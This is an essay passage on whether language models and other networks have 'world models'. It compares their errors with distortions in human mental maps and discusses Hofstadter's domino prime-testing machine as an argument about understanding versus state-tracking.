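A common reply to demanding standards for world models is that people would fail them too. Psychologists have found large errors in people's mental maps. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported that people tend to think Reno is northeast of San Diego, when it is northwest. People probably infer the direction between the cities from the direction between the states, and Nevada as a whole lies east of California. Llama-2 may represent locations in a similar way, since probes locate places mostly by getting the country right.

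People's mental maps can also be inconsistent. Ian Moar and Gordon Bower found in 1983 that residents of Cambridge, England, remembered the angles between streets as closer to right angles than they really were. For three streets that form a triangle, the remembered angles added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible on a flat map. If this kind of inconsistency showed that someone had no model of a city, these residents would have no model of the city they lived in.

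Yildirim and Paul add that people leave out much of what they could represent. They cite work by Ho and colleagues on maze planning, which models people as representing only some of the walls and still planning about as good a route. Such an omission is different from an error, because a planner who ignores a distant wall still has a correct, simplified representation of the maze and can look at the wall again if the goal changes.

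The comparison with people works against anyone who requires a world model to be complete, accurate or perfectly consistent, but it doesn't show that every patchwork is a world model. A sceptic could accept the psychological evidence and conclude that people also navigate partly by heuristics, without any single map. Similar errors also don't imply similar abilities. Cambridge residents who remember streets as meeting at impossible angles can presumably still get home after a wrong turn, whereas a single unexpected turn seems to have ruined most routes produced by the taxi network trained on shortest paths.

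Even this contrast is somewhat unfair, because a driver who takes a wrong turn can see street signs and landmarks, while the network has only its list of turns. A fairer comparison would be with a blindfolded passenger who hears each turn and has to say what to do next. People might do badly at that, and their errors would be more useful for judging the networks than the general point that human memory is imperfect.

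Another possible standard, raised by Millière and Buckner, is that a system should be able to use its model "offline" to imagine what would happen before acting. People do this with their distorted mental maps when they plan a journey. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves on its internal board. If it doesn't, it wouldn't count as a simulator, but the representational sense of "world model" doesn't require planning.

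### Tracking dominoes without seeing the point

Gupta and Pruthi argue that even a complete world model could fall short of understanding. One of their examples comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer that tests whether a number is prime, using dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test 641, someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes at the start and tips the first one. Chains of falling dominoes then check for possible divisors. Dominoes fall along a path called the divisor stretch if the chains find a divisor, and along the prime stretch if they don't.

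Suppose somebody asks why a domino on the divisor stretch never falls. A system that tracked every domino could answer that the domino's neighbours never fell, and could trace this back through the network to the first domino. The answer would be true, but it would miss the explanation that matters, which is that 641 is prime. Someone who understood the machine would also know at once that 642 dominoes would set off the divisor stretch, because 642 is even, while the system that tracks dominoes would have to work through the falls to find out.

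A defender could reply that a better world model would include the fact that 641 is prime as part of the state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the idea of a world model impossible to refute, because defenders could add to the list of states any aspect of understanding that a model failed to capture.

This is a fair complaint about the concept, but it applies less to claims about a particular network. Researchers could train a probe to read from the network whether the number is prime, before any domino reaches either stretch. They could then edit that representation and check whether the network's prediction switches from one stretch to the other. A network that merely tracked dominoes would fail this test, so one that passed would represent primality and use it. Gupta and Pruthi could still say that using a fact to predict how the dominoes fall is different from understanding why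 that fact explains it.
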